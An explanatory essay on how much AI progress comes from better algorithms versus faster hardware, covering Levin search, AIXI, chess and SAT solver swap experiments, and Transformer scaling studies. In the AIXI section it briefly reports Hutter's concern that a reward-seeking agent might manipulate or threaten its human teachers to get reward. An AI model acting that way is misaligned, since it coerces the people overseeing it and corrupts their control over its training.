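*Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011) states the theorem as Levin published it: for any search problem, some algorithm is optimal up to a constant factor and a modest added amount that depends on the length of the input. This seems to remove the need to invent good algorithms, because the optimal algorithm would find one by search and run nearly as fast.

Theorists call the factor 2^ℓ "constant" because it depends only on the program and doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but it can still be enormous. If a 20-bit program would solve a problem in one second, Levin search may take 12 days. With a 40-bit program it may take 35,000 years, and useful programs are usually at least thousands of bits long. Hutter found a way to reduce the factor to 5 for well-defined problems, but his method adds a fixed running time that is even larger.

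Levin doubts that the constant has to be enormous. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping around in trees, yet people prove Fermat's theorem, so brains must have an efficient and fairly universal way of guessing built in. He firmly supports the programming claim. Computers can already search every mathematics and physics paper ever written, and in his words, "The limitation is not in physical capacity." He thinks they need a programming language that wastes almost no bits, since each wasted bit doubles the search time. He admits that he has only a feeling that brains have such a language.

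If he is right, I think much of the software is already in the language. A language in which good mathematical ideas are short must favour the kinds of ideas that work in mathematics, and evolution may have found it through a vast amount of trial and error. Experiments in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* show the effect on a small scale. The program reused its solutions to earlier problems to change which programs it would try next. This made the search about 1,000 times faster, which in Levin's terms is a saving of about 10 bits.

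### Does "no free lunch" rule out a general learner?

Another group of theorems seems to show that no program could be generally intelligent on any hardware. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes David Wolpert's 1996 proof that every learning method, averaged across all possible yes-or-no problems, is right about unseen examples 50 percent of the time, the same as tossing a coin.

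Ebtekar and colleagues prove a version of this by counting. Suppose an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range, and we learn that it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. Most people would guess that it also leaves 0 unchanged. But 19^16 rules, about 288 quintillion, fit the three examples, and they split equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. One such rule takes the remainder when *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) is divided by 19, and it turns 0 into 9. A faster computer can list the candidates sooner, but speed provides no basis for choosing among them.

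Past experience alone doesn't solve this. Even if simple rules worked on earlier problems, expecting them to work on the next one is also a guess about an unseen case, so the same count applies. Evolution has the same difficulty. If a population began with every possible rule in equal numbers, the creatures that survived the first three tests would do no better than chance on the fourth.

So every learner needs some preference that doesn't come from its data, and hardware doesn't supply one. A single method can still do well on structured problems if it does worse on noise, which nobody wants to predict. People often conclude from the theorems that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed method, but the theorems give equal weight to every possible problem, and nearly all possible problems are pure noise. Fewer than one in 500,000 random strings of digits can be shortened by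 20 bits or more. Real data can be shortened a great deal because the world is, in the words of *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), "massively structured".

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether one preference could work across very different problems. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as images, and gave them to networks designed for images. The tables had no spatial layout, but the networks still fitted the correct labels more readily than random labels. They also found that the language model GPT-3 strongly favoured number sequences that short formulas could produce. Even untrained networks with random weights had some of this preference.

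This is decent evidence that a general learner can use one broad preference for simplicity, though it covers only the kinds of data they tried. Whether neural networks approximate Solomonoff's method in any stronger sense is unsettled, and Ebtekar and colleagues call their own evidence preliminary. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains the method's success even in theory. The method's guarantee comes from giving every computable pattern some weight, and a program's length depends on the language it is written in. For any particular sequence, the choice of universal computer can change the assigned probability by an arbitrarily large factor.

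Ebtekar's group answers the language problem by measuring a program's length relative to a stock of information that someone already has. For someone with access to the web, for example, a program that produces *Hamlet* can be just a short command to download it. They prove that their predictor can do much worse than a rival only if the rival's code contains information about the data that isn't in the stock. I find this solution reasonable, but it weakens the case for hardware, because if the stock includes the web and all its program libraries, the "short program" relies on decades of other people's software.

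### Is AIXI a good definition of intelligence?

Hutter offered AIXI as both an extreme case and a definition of intelligence, and argued that it was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. This is partly true by construction, because he ranks agents by their expected reward using the same weights that AIXI uses to choose its actions, so AIXI must come first. He wrote that he expected AIXI to be the best learner in a more independent sense too, but had not proved it. He also showed that no universal agent can always approach the best possible average reward. For example, if a world contains two doors and one of them locks forever behind whoever enters, an agent that knows nothing may pick that one and never reach a better reward behind the other.

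The sense in which AIXI is intelligent also ignores how much computation it uses. Yet most of what we admire in a clever person is the ability to find a good answer without trying everything. To read a message encrypted with RSA, for example, an eavesdropper has to find the two prime factors of a huge number. Hutter counts this as easy for AIXI because it needs very few examples to learn the task, and he ignores the time spent on factoring. McCarthy took heavy computation as a sign that the designers lacked understanding, and by that test AIXI is about the worst design possible.

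Hutter himself raised other problems. A robot that starts with no knowledge may drain its battery before it learns to recharge, so it needs some built-in abilities. An agent that wants reward from human teachers might manipulate or threaten them to get it. His most serious worry was that evolution could have stored the results of an immense search in our genes, and that no short program could repeat the search in a reasonable time. He conceded that in that case "the important part is still missing" from his theory.

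### How much does software have to save?

In his defence, Hutter said he had reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions". I think he was largely right, though "mere" understates how hard those questions are. If a short program with unlimited compute could do nearly everything we ask of intelligence, then the main job of better software is to get similar results with less calculation. Somebody still has to set the goal and provide facts about the world.

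The time Levin's search takes depends on ℓ + log2 *T*, where ℓ is the length of the program in bits and *T* is its running time. Knowing one bit of the right program in advance therefore saves as much time as doubling the speed of the hardware. Knowing 100 bits shortens the search by a factor of about 10^30, a larger speedup than chipmakers will ever deliver.

Blind trial and error could still, in principle, refute the claim that building intelligence requires understanding it, provided that people could recognise success. But every search we can run in practice may be too small to succeed without some understanding of intelligence.

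Training a neural network is also a search, but a far better one than Levin's. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings. Training follows the slope of the error instead of trying the settings one by one. By a common rule of thumb, training on 100 billion pieces of text takes about 6 × 10^20 operations, which a large computing centre can do in minutes or hours. The result won't be the best possible network, but it may be good enough to be useful. This method reduces the computation by a larger factor than any conceivable improvement in hardware could. Nobody has proved whether reaching general intelligence with methods like it would take ten times more compute, 10^20 times more, or another idea as good as following the slope.

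## Experiments that swap the program or the machine

Theory shows that a better method can save more calculation than any faster machine could supply, but it doesn't show how much programmers have saved in practice. For some tasks, researchers can measure this by running an old program on a new computer and a new program on an old computer, then comparing both with the original pairing. If the old program does nearly as well as the new one when run on the new computer, most of the improvement came from hardware, but if it still does badly, most came from software.

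### Two matches that give different answers

In *How Much Chess Engine Progress Is About Adapting to Bigger Computers?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2021) offered prizes of up to $10,000 for a clean version of this experiment with chess programs. He wanted to separate the progress due to better software, to bigger computers, and to software that suits bigger computers.

Christiano proposed two matches between an old program and a new one. In the first, the old program runs on the hardware of its day, and the experimenter finds out how little compute the new program needs to beat it. In the second, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter finds out how much compute the old program needs to catch up. Christiano imagined that the new program might win the first match with 1 percent of the old hardware, while the old program might need 10,000 times the modern hardware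 in the second. Software progress would then be worth a factor of 100 or 10,000, and both figures would be correct. The factor of 100 measures improvement at the task the old program's developers were working on, while the factor of 10,000 also reflects that they never designed it for such a large machine.

Software is hard to separate from the hardware used to develop it. A modern chess program may contain tables of solved endgames and rules that its developers tuned by having it play enormous numbers of games. When it runs on an old computer, it still uses the results of calculations that the old computer could never have done. Christiano wanted to exclude such material, or at least measure its effect.

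### Chess

The difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A player rated *d* points higher should average 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 200 points predicts a score of 76 percent, and a lead of 400 predicts 91 percent.

A LessWrong forum user who posts as hippke tested a modern program at old speeds. Hippke (2021), in *A Closer Look at Chess Scalings (into the Past)*, started with Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016, and halved its thinking time twelve times, playing each version against the one before. Every row of this table has a sixteenth of the compute of the row above:

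| Positions examined per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

The first sixteenfold cut lowers the rating by 97 points, and the last lowers it by 899. The world champion Garry Kasparov was rated about 2860 when IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997. On this curve, Stockfish 8 reaches that rating by examining roughly 86,000 positions per move. McCarthy's figure for beating a champion by brute force was 200 million positions a second, over 2,000 times as many each second as Stockfish needs for a whole move.

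Hippke concluded that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1997 PC, a level that PC programs actually reached only in about 2006. The dates are rough, because the match between search speeds and years could be off by a factor of a few. Nobody had optimised Stockfish 8 for such old machines, though, and doing so might have made it a few times faster.

For chess, then, the programming claim was true for about ten years, because the hardware was good enough and the program was missing. A programmer in 1997 might not have been able to write that program, though, because Stockfish's developers test changes by playing thousands of quick games, which takes a lot of modern computing. But Stockfish 8 contains no neural network trained on modern hardware, since its developers didn't add neural networks until version 12.

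Hippke later tried the opposite swap, running an old program on new hardware. In a comment under *Benchmarking an Old Chess Engine on New Hardware* (2021), Hippke reported a match on a rented modern server between Stockfish 13 and Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s. Rebel played 1,911 games, drew 18 and lost the rest. Hippke estimated from these results that the new hardware, which let Rebel examine about 200 times as many positions per move, had raised its rating from 2415 to 2689. Stockfish 13 was rated 3630 on the same hardware. The new hardware therefore closed 274 points of a 1,215-point gap, or 23 percent.

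Over a shorter period the machine looks more important. In the roughly eight years between Stockfish 3, released in 2013, and Stockfish 13, a good desktop processor became about eight times faster. The extra speed would have closed half the gap between the two versions on a public rating list, or 30 percent of the wider gap that Stockfish's developers measured by playing versions against each other. Closing the whole gap would have required a processor about 32 times faster.

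Hippke's explanation was that each doubling of compute adds fewer points than the last, so the hardware share shrinks over longer periods, and "a fixed percentage is not a good answer". The share also depends on whether progress is measured in rating points or in doublings of compute. Rebel needed about 800 times as much compute as Stockfish 13 to play equally well. If hardware gave a factor of 200 and software a factor of 800, then hardware supplied 7.6 of the 17.3 doublings, or 44 percent, compared with 23 percent of the gain in rating points.

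Before these experiments, the usual estimate was that hardware accounted for about half of the progress in software performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and that hardware could account for about half of this, though the estimates were very noisy. The results were similar for the board game Go and several kinds of physics simulation. Across the areas Grace examined, gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. She worked mostly from competition results and published records, and often had to estimate the software's part by subtracting the probable effect of hardware from the total, a step that swapping the program or the machine avoids.

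### A contest between old and new solvers

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested all four combinations of old and new programs and machines. SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together. A small example is planning a dinner where Ann or Bob must come, Bob won't come without Cat, and Cat won't sit with Dan. Real problems can have many thousands of conditions.

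An older solver makes a choice, works out its consequences, and goes back when it reaches a contradiction. Suppose that inviting both Ann and Dan always leads to a contradiction, but only after several more choices. The older solver may rediscover this thousands of times in different parts of the search. Solvers from the late 1990s onwards analyse each contradiction, find the choices responsible, and add a new condition such as "not both Ann and Dan", so they never have to explore that combination again. Researchers call this conflict-driven clause learning.

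The old computer was a 1999 Pentium III running at 467 MHz and the new one had 2019 Intel processors running at 3 GHz. Three solvers dated from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. Each got 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. On average they solved this many:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

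New software on the old machine beat old software on the new machine by 94 to 80. Fichte and colleagues treated this as a slight advantage for software, because the result depended on how they counted. When they credited each combination with every problem that at least one of its solvers could solve, both scored 124.

The new computer alone added 27 solved problems and the new solvers alone added 41, for a total of 68. Changing both, shown in the bottom right corner, added 138, so about half of the improvement appeared only when both changed. The new computer added 97 problems with the new solvers, over three times as many as with the old ones.

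The newer machine helped some programs much more than others. Grasp, from 1996, went from 73 problems to only 76, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. The researchers also tested solvers of different generations that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style. His version of the oldest method solved 6 problems on the 1999 computer and 4 on the 2019 computer. The newer hardware didn't help this method on these problems until it was combined with Knuth's separate program for simplifying the conditions, which raised its total to 45. His clause-learning solver went from 31 to 98.

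These figures count the problems solved within 15 minutes. They don't measure speed-ups, because a program that needs 16 minutes for a problem scores the same as one that needs far longer. The new solvers on the new machine solved nearly all the problems, which probably hides some of their advantage. The winner of the 2019 competition did unexpectedly badly on the old computer, perhaps because its developers had tuned it for modern ones.

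### Gains that depend on the size of the problem

Airlines and factories use a related kind of program, called a mathematical-programming solver, to find the cheapest plan that satisfies a set of constraints. The problem is much harder when some quantities, such as the number of warehouses to open, must be whole numbers. Modern solvers use many tricks to narrow the search. One is to add limits called cutting planes, which rule out some fractional values without ruling out any valid plan. For example, if *x* is a whole number and 2*x* can't exceed 7, ordinary algebra allows values up to 3.5, but the solver can lower the limit to 3.

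Koch and colleagues compared solvers from about 2001 with those of 2020, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recount in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that, according to this and later work, software and hardware together have made solving whole-number problems between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate of a 780,000-fold speed-up from software alone between 1991 and 2015, which is a doubling about every 15 months.

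Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, examined a 21-year record of solver progress on fixed hardware. They noted that the head of a company selling such a solver had designed the benchmark and done the analysis, which calls for some caution because he had a reason to want large gains. They also noted that the tests stopped any solver that took too long, which made the worst old solvers look better than they were and so understated the gains.

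Solvers may be unusual. In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president reported that in many areas, gains from algorithms had far exceeded gains from processor speed. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, objected that the evidence came from a single example, linear solvers. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, where a family is all the known exact methods for one problem. Around half had improved little or not at all since the first method. Another 14 percent had improved so much that no hardware could have done the same.

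The share of families that had improved faster than hardware also rose with the amount of data, from 18 percent for problems with a thousand items to 30 percent for a million and 43 percent for a billion. As with the search through a sorted list of names, a better method often saves more as the number of items grows.

Bigger computers can increase the value of a better algorithm, because people use them on bigger problems. The economist Robin Hanson collected cases in which both kinds of progress were huge. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, he cited 25 years of work on a common type of system of equations, in which hardware improved performance by a factor of 10^4 and software by 10^6, for a total of 10^10 if the two multiply.

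### What a fixed task leaves out

Each of these tasks has had the same precise definition for decades. The rules for legal chess moves are the same now as in 1994, and anybody can check a solution to a SAT problem. Researchers need precise, stable definitions to compare programs from different decades, but these also make the tasks a poor sample of what people mean by intelligence.

A swap experiment can measure how much faster a new program is than an old one only if the old one can do the task at all, however badly. One commenter on Christiano's proposal similarly complained that tasks with long, steady records are ones where nobody made a sudden breakthrough. Swap experiments therefore tend to leave out the cases where the missing program mattered most. General intelligence may be one of them, since there was no general program in 1999 to run on a new computer.

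Progress on a fixed measure can also be narrow. A solver that has become 780,000 times faster can schedule a factory but still can't play chess, which is all Stockfish can do. Grace warned that easily measured qualities may improve faster than the ones we care about, in which case her measures would overestimate useful progress. For example, it is easier to measure how accurately a program transcribes speech in one setting than to count the settings in which it works.

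Christiano replied to such doubts that chess and neural networks are different but related. He argued that if doubling the research effort doubles performance in several unrelated fields, that is some reason to expect the same in another. This seems a fair basis for a guess, but experiments on language models are better evidence. Predicting text also has a fixed measure of success, but doing it well requires a much wider range of abilities than playing chess does.

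### Taking a language model apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT asked which inventions had reduced the computing power needed to train language models. They mainly compared two network designs.

The older one is the LSTM (long short-term memory). It reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and after each token it updates a fixed-size list of numbers that serves as its memory. Learned "gates" control how much old information to keep and how much new information to add. If the first word of a paragraph matters for predicting the hundredth, the LSTM has to retain information about that word through all the updates in between.

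The Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, keeps a separate set of numbers for every token it has read. To predict the next token, it calculates how relevant each earlier one is and averages their numbers, weighted by relevance. This process, called attention, lets the model use the first word of a passage directly, without carrying it through all the words in between.

The researchers first did ablations, in which they removed or reverted one part of a working system to see how much worse it got. They measured the result as a compute-equivalent gain. If the older method needs 200 units of compute to reach some level of error and the newer one needs 100, the gain is 2. Most parts of the Transformer gave a gain of less than 2. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44. Moving the point at which the network rescales its numbers gave 1.87, and a newer way of rescaling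 them gave 1.09. Different schedules for adjusting the step size during training made less than a 5 percent difference.

When Gundlach and colleagues compared a complete modern Transformer with a complete LSTM, the gain was 7.9. If the separate gains were independent, the total would be their product, which is 21.7 including the change from LSTM to Transformer.

They suggested an analogy with cars. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. A mechanic who swapped the parts one at a time would blame each old part for some of the same mismatch and overestimate the total improvement. The size of the discrepancy depends on the method, since using individual training runs instead of fitted curves reduces the 7.9 to 5.9. Either way, there is reason to be cautious about adding up published improvements, which researchers usually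 test one at a time.

A gain of 7.9 is also surprisingly small. Ho and colleagues had used the historical record of models to estimate a gain of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

### Why the gain grows with compute

The Transformer's gain of 7.9 applies to one fairly high level of error. When Gundlach and colleagues set a lower target, which takes more training to reach, the gain rose to 29.

A little algebra explains this. Call the part of the error that more compute can remove the reducible error. Suppose that with compute *C* the old method has a reducible error of *aC^(−α)* and the new one has *a′C^(−α′)*. The constants *a* and *a′* set the height of each curve, and *α* and *α′* set how quickly it falls. To match an old model that used compute *C*, the new method needs some smaller amount *K*, such that

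*a′K^(−α′) = aC^(−α)*

Solving for *K* gives *K = (a′/a)^(1/α′) × C^(α/α′)*. The gain is *C/K*, so

*gain = (a/a′)^(1/α′) × C^(1 − α/α′)*

If both errors fall at the same rate, *α* equals *α′*, so the exponent of *C* is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method's error falls faster, *α′* is larger than *α*, so the exponent is positive and the gain grows with scale.

The measured values were *a* = 39.7 and *α* = 0.067 for the LSTM, and *a′* = 74.9 and *α′* = 0.089 for a Transformer with early-style parts. Ten times more compute removes about 14 percent of the LSTM's reducible error and 18.5 percent of the Transformer's. Because of this difference, the gain is proportional to *C*^0.25, so it grows from about 7 when the LSTM has 10^16 FLOP to about 220 when it has 10^22.

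Most of the other improvements barely changed the exponent. A fully modern Transformer had an exponent of 0.093, close to the early-style version's 0.089, so nearly all the benefit of the newer parts was a fixed factor. Replacing the standard rule for adjusting the weights with an older one also left the exponent almost unchanged.

As in Christiano's two matches, the size of the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM depends on whose compute budget we fix. Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023. If an LSTM had that budget, the fitted curves imply that a Transformer could match it with about 1/230 as much compute. If the Transformer had that budget, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much to match it. The published estimates fix the Transformer's budget, which gives larger numbers.

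Replacing LSTMs with Transformers gives an estimated gain of about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets. Extrapolated to 2023 budgets, the gain is 352-fold, even if the people training the Transformers chose their sizes badly.

### How to divide the compute

Many of them probably did choose badly. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger network must be trained on less text.

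In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in computing power to enlarge the network. Under their formula, a tenfold increase meant a network 5.4 times as large, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who tested the idea with a model called Chinchilla, found that the network and the text should grow about equally, by roughly a factor of three each. Later researchers traced the earlier mistake to small test models, some uncounted weights, and an unsuitable setting for the start of training.

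Gundlach and colleagues give Chinchilla's formula for the error as

*1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28*

The second term falls as the network grows, and the third falls as the amount of text grows. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a network of about 50 billion weights trained on about 43 billion tokens. The reducible error is then 0.53, and over four-fifths of it comes from having too little text. With the same compute, Chinchilla's rule gives about 6 billion weights and 370 billion tokens, for a reducible error of 0.43. Chinchilla's rule would need 3.7 times less compute to reach 0.53.

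The improvement requires only knowing the right proportions, so it is purely a software improvement. But it is small at the scale of Kaplan's experiments, where the two rules nearly agree, and grows at larger scales, so someone with only a small computer would have had little reason to care about it. The 3.7 figure also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

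### The same models, growing by 63 percent or by nothing

The two gains that grow with compute, 352-fold and 3.7-fold, multiply to about 1,300. The remaining improvements contribute a factor of about 2.6 at every scale, so the total gain since 2012 is 3,360-fold at 2023 budgets. Because the gains multiply, their shares have to be calculated with logarithms, and the two that grow with compute make up 88 percent of the total.

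This changes what an annual rate of software progress means. The compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, so a software gain that grows with compute would rise every year even if nobody invented anything, and would stop rising if compute stopped growing. For example, the 2017 Transformer became more valuable in 2020 because people could afford to train bigger ones.

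Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same method with more compute each year. These networks are divided into parts, only a few of which process any given token, whereas an ordinary "dense" Transformer uses all its weights every time. The series' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, while its gain over dense Transformers stays at a factor of about 2, a growth rate of 0 percent. Both figures are correct, but the 63 percent is no reason to expect next year's models to be that much more efficient than this year's, because the series contains no new inventions.

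The gain from software also depends on how much computation is used. At 10^16 FLOP, software since 2012 may have given only about a 20-fold gain, while hardware that doubles in performance every two years improves 32-fold in ten years. A university group with a few processors could therefore reasonably conclude that hardware had helped it more than software over the decade, even if a large company could conclude the opposite.

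### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest Transformer in these scaling experiments had 29 million weights, and the final set of experiments ran on eight processors in three days. By the 6*ND* rule, the largest run took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 estimate therefore extends a fitted line to about 65,000 times more compute than any of the tests used.

A small error in the slope becomes large over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent up or down, while keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without adjusting the rest of the formula, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The second range is less worrying than it looks because it includes curves that don't fit the errors they measured. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the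 total in every case.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. In these experiments, a Transformer could use 128 tokens at once, while training propagated the LSTM's errors back through only 32, following earlier practice. Better settings might raise the LSTM's exponent, which affects the extrapolation more than anything else. Droppo and Elibol provide some independent support for the difference, having found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs in speech models. However, studies of other pairs of network designs have often found no difference in slope.

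The researchers' total omits several probable sources of progress. They did not test better training data, and they judged the published estimates of gains from data (up to threefold) and from better ways of dividing text into tokens (about 1.7-fold) too uncertain to include. These gains could explain much of the 6.5-fold gap between their total and the 22,000 from the historical record. They also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards, and everything invented after 2023. Reinforcement learning has since become a large part of how companies train their best models, so the 88 percent describes an earlier period.

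### Why hardware has no fixed share

The percentage of progress that came from the machines is hard to define. When the two kinds of gain simply multiply, as with a computer 200 times faster and a program 800 times more efficient, we can at least count the doublings from each. But when the program's value depends on the size of the machine, even counting doublings doesn't separate their contributions.

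Software's share of the credit for an improvement can depend on whether the program or the machine changes first. Suppose a laboratory moves from an LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOP to an early-style Transformer trained with 10^22. By the fitted curves, an LSTM would need about 1.3 billion times the original compute to do as well. If the laboratory increases the compute first, the compute contributes a factor of a million and the Transformer then contributes 1,300, so software gets about a third of the credit on a logarithmic scale. If it changes the program first, the Transformer contributes a factor of only 14 and software gets an eighth, even though the final model is the same. The SAT contest has the same feature, since half of its improvement came from neither the solvers alone nor the computer alone.

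Knuth's oldest solver is the clearest evidence here against the hardware claim, because it gained nothing from a far better machine. The evidence on the programming claim is mixed. Chess fits McCarthy's view that old computers were fast enough, since a 1997 PC could have played as well as Kasparov. Language models don't fit it so far. On an older machine that could manage only 10^16 FLOP, the modern Transformer would have improved on an LSTM by a factor of about ten but would still have been a very poor model. McCarthy could answer that he had a different program in mind, and swap experiments can only test programs that have been written.

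## What released AI models show about computing power and method

Researchers compare network designs using small networks, because nobody would pay to train an enormous LSTM that they expect to perform badly. Companies have released models trained with millions of times more compute than those networks, but the companies change the design, training text, method and chips all at once, so researchers have to work out afterwards how much each change contributed.

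### Splitting progress between compute and method

Most researchers use regression, which finds the formula that comes closest to a set of measurements. They list models with their training compute, release date and test score, then fit something like

*score = a + k × log10(compute) + g × year*

Here *k* is the number of points that ten times more compute adds, and *g* is the number that models gain each year with the same compute. Researchers don't measure software quality directly. They estimate how much of the improvement came from compute and call the rest algorithmic progress, so *g* also includes the effects of better training text, training on questions like those in the test, and any errors in the compute figures.

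The formula can't separate the effects of compute and software when compute and release date rise together. Suppose each year's models use ten times the compute of the previous year's and score 12 points higher. The formula fits perfectly whether we attribute the gain entirely to compute (*k* = 12, *g* = 0), entirely to software (*k* = 0, *g* = 12), or equally to both. More models on the same trend wouldn't help. Separating the two requires models off the trend, such as a small model released late or an unusually large one released early.

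The real record is fairly close to this bad case. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that training compute and the length of the tasks that AI models can complete both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. To forecast what would happen if compute growth slowed, they had to make an assumption about how spending on compute leads to better algorithms.

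*Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of the 22,000-fold estimate of software progress, used 231 models tested on predicting Wikipedia articles or newspaper text. It adapted Chinchilla's formula for prediction error by counting newer models as if they had larger networks and more training text. If size counted for 40 percent more each year, a 2020 network with a billion weights would be treated like a 2018 network with 1.96 billion. The best fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 14 months.

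Physical compute grew about a million-fold while software improved by a factor of 22,000. Counted in doublings, compute supplied slightly under two-thirds of the combined gain. A second calculation, which averaged the credit over every order in which the changes could have happened, put compute's share at 60 to 95 percent. Software's share fell over time, from about 41 percent between a simple 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM to only 7 percent between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-3.

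The same analysis put the gain from switching to Transformers at a factor of 7.2, even at the compute used by 2023's largest models. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments imply a factor in the hundreds. One reason for the gap is that the regression assumed that every Transformer cut error by the same percentage, so it couldn't detect a design that reduces error faster as compute grows. Versions of the formula that allowed the rate to change over time fitted the data about equally well, so 231 models were too few to show whether it did.

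Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more serious objection. The formula assumes that all developers releasing models in a given year have equally good software, but laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the regression attributes some of the methods' effect to data and underestimates software progress. If those laboratories use less data because they are already ahead, the regression overestimates it. In simulations where software improved by 45 percent a year, the regression estimated 16.5 percent in the first case and 93 percent in the second, though Whitfill warned against taking the exact sizes seriously.

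Whitfill also found a sign that the historical estimate is too high. A re-analysis of the Chinchilla experiments, which kept the method fixed, gave an exponent of about 0.37 for how quickly error falls as text is added, while the historical regression gave about 0.04. Estimating the rate of progress involves dividing by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. If that applied to the whole estimate, the 8 months would become about 6 years. The two exponents could differ for other reasons, including the sizes of the models, and Whitfill called the calculation a first pass. Anson Ho, one of the original study's first authors, conceded in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that it was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

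### Why one estimate is 3-fold a year and another is 60-fold

One way around the problem is to measure the effect of compute using only models that share a method. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this after putting 179 models on a common scale. They had 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, and no model had taken them all. They assumed that a model with capability *C* taking a test of difficulty *D* gets a score of

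*1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))*

where *α* is larger for tests whose questions are all about equally hard. A model exactly as capable as the test is difficult scores 50 percent. If one model took an easy test and another a hard one, a third that took both provides the link between them.

Meta released three families of Llama models, each with four sizes trained in the same way. Within a family, multiplying compute by ten raised capability by an average of 0.39 units. The best models of each period gained about 0.30 units a year beyond what their compute predicted. Reaching a given capability therefore took about one-sixth as much compute each year as it had the year before.

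The estimate of 6 depends heavily on the three Llama families. Two give estimates of 4 and 5, but the third gives 20, because its larger models gained less from their extra compute and the formula attributes the difference to software. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1 to 50. The estimate of 6 still fits the overall trend. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year in total, which leaves 0.25 units to come from compute, and that would require compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year. On these figures, software supplied slightly more than half of the improvement.

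The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) found much faster progress by following a different set of models. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a test score, finds each model that reached it with less training compute than any before, and draws a line through those models. The slope varies by score. The median slope implies that the compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold each year, while an average weighted by the analyst's judgment of each line implies a 60-fold fall.

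| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models on 38 benchmarks | about 6-fold |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach each score, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

Much of the difference arises because a company catching up to last year's best model can train a small network to imitate it, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97 percent of the original's abilities with 3 percent of the compute. But a laboratory trying to surpass the best existing model has no better model to imitate. A 60-fold yearly saving in the compute needed to match old abilities therefore doesn't mean that a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could improve its best model as fast as if its compute were growing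 60-fold a year.

The benchmarks also matter, because companies get publicity from high scores on well-known exams but little benefit from predicting old newspaper text. Some of the recent gains may therefore come from training models specially for those exams. The period matters too, because MIRI's figures include the arrival of reasoning models and the 2012–2023 data do not.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the 8-month halving beside a guess of "maybe ~4x/year" by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and an estimate of about threefold a year based on the falling prices of open models. All three correspond to halving times of six to eight months. Such close agreement is surprising, because prices reflect the cost of running models, which can fall without any change in the cost of training them.

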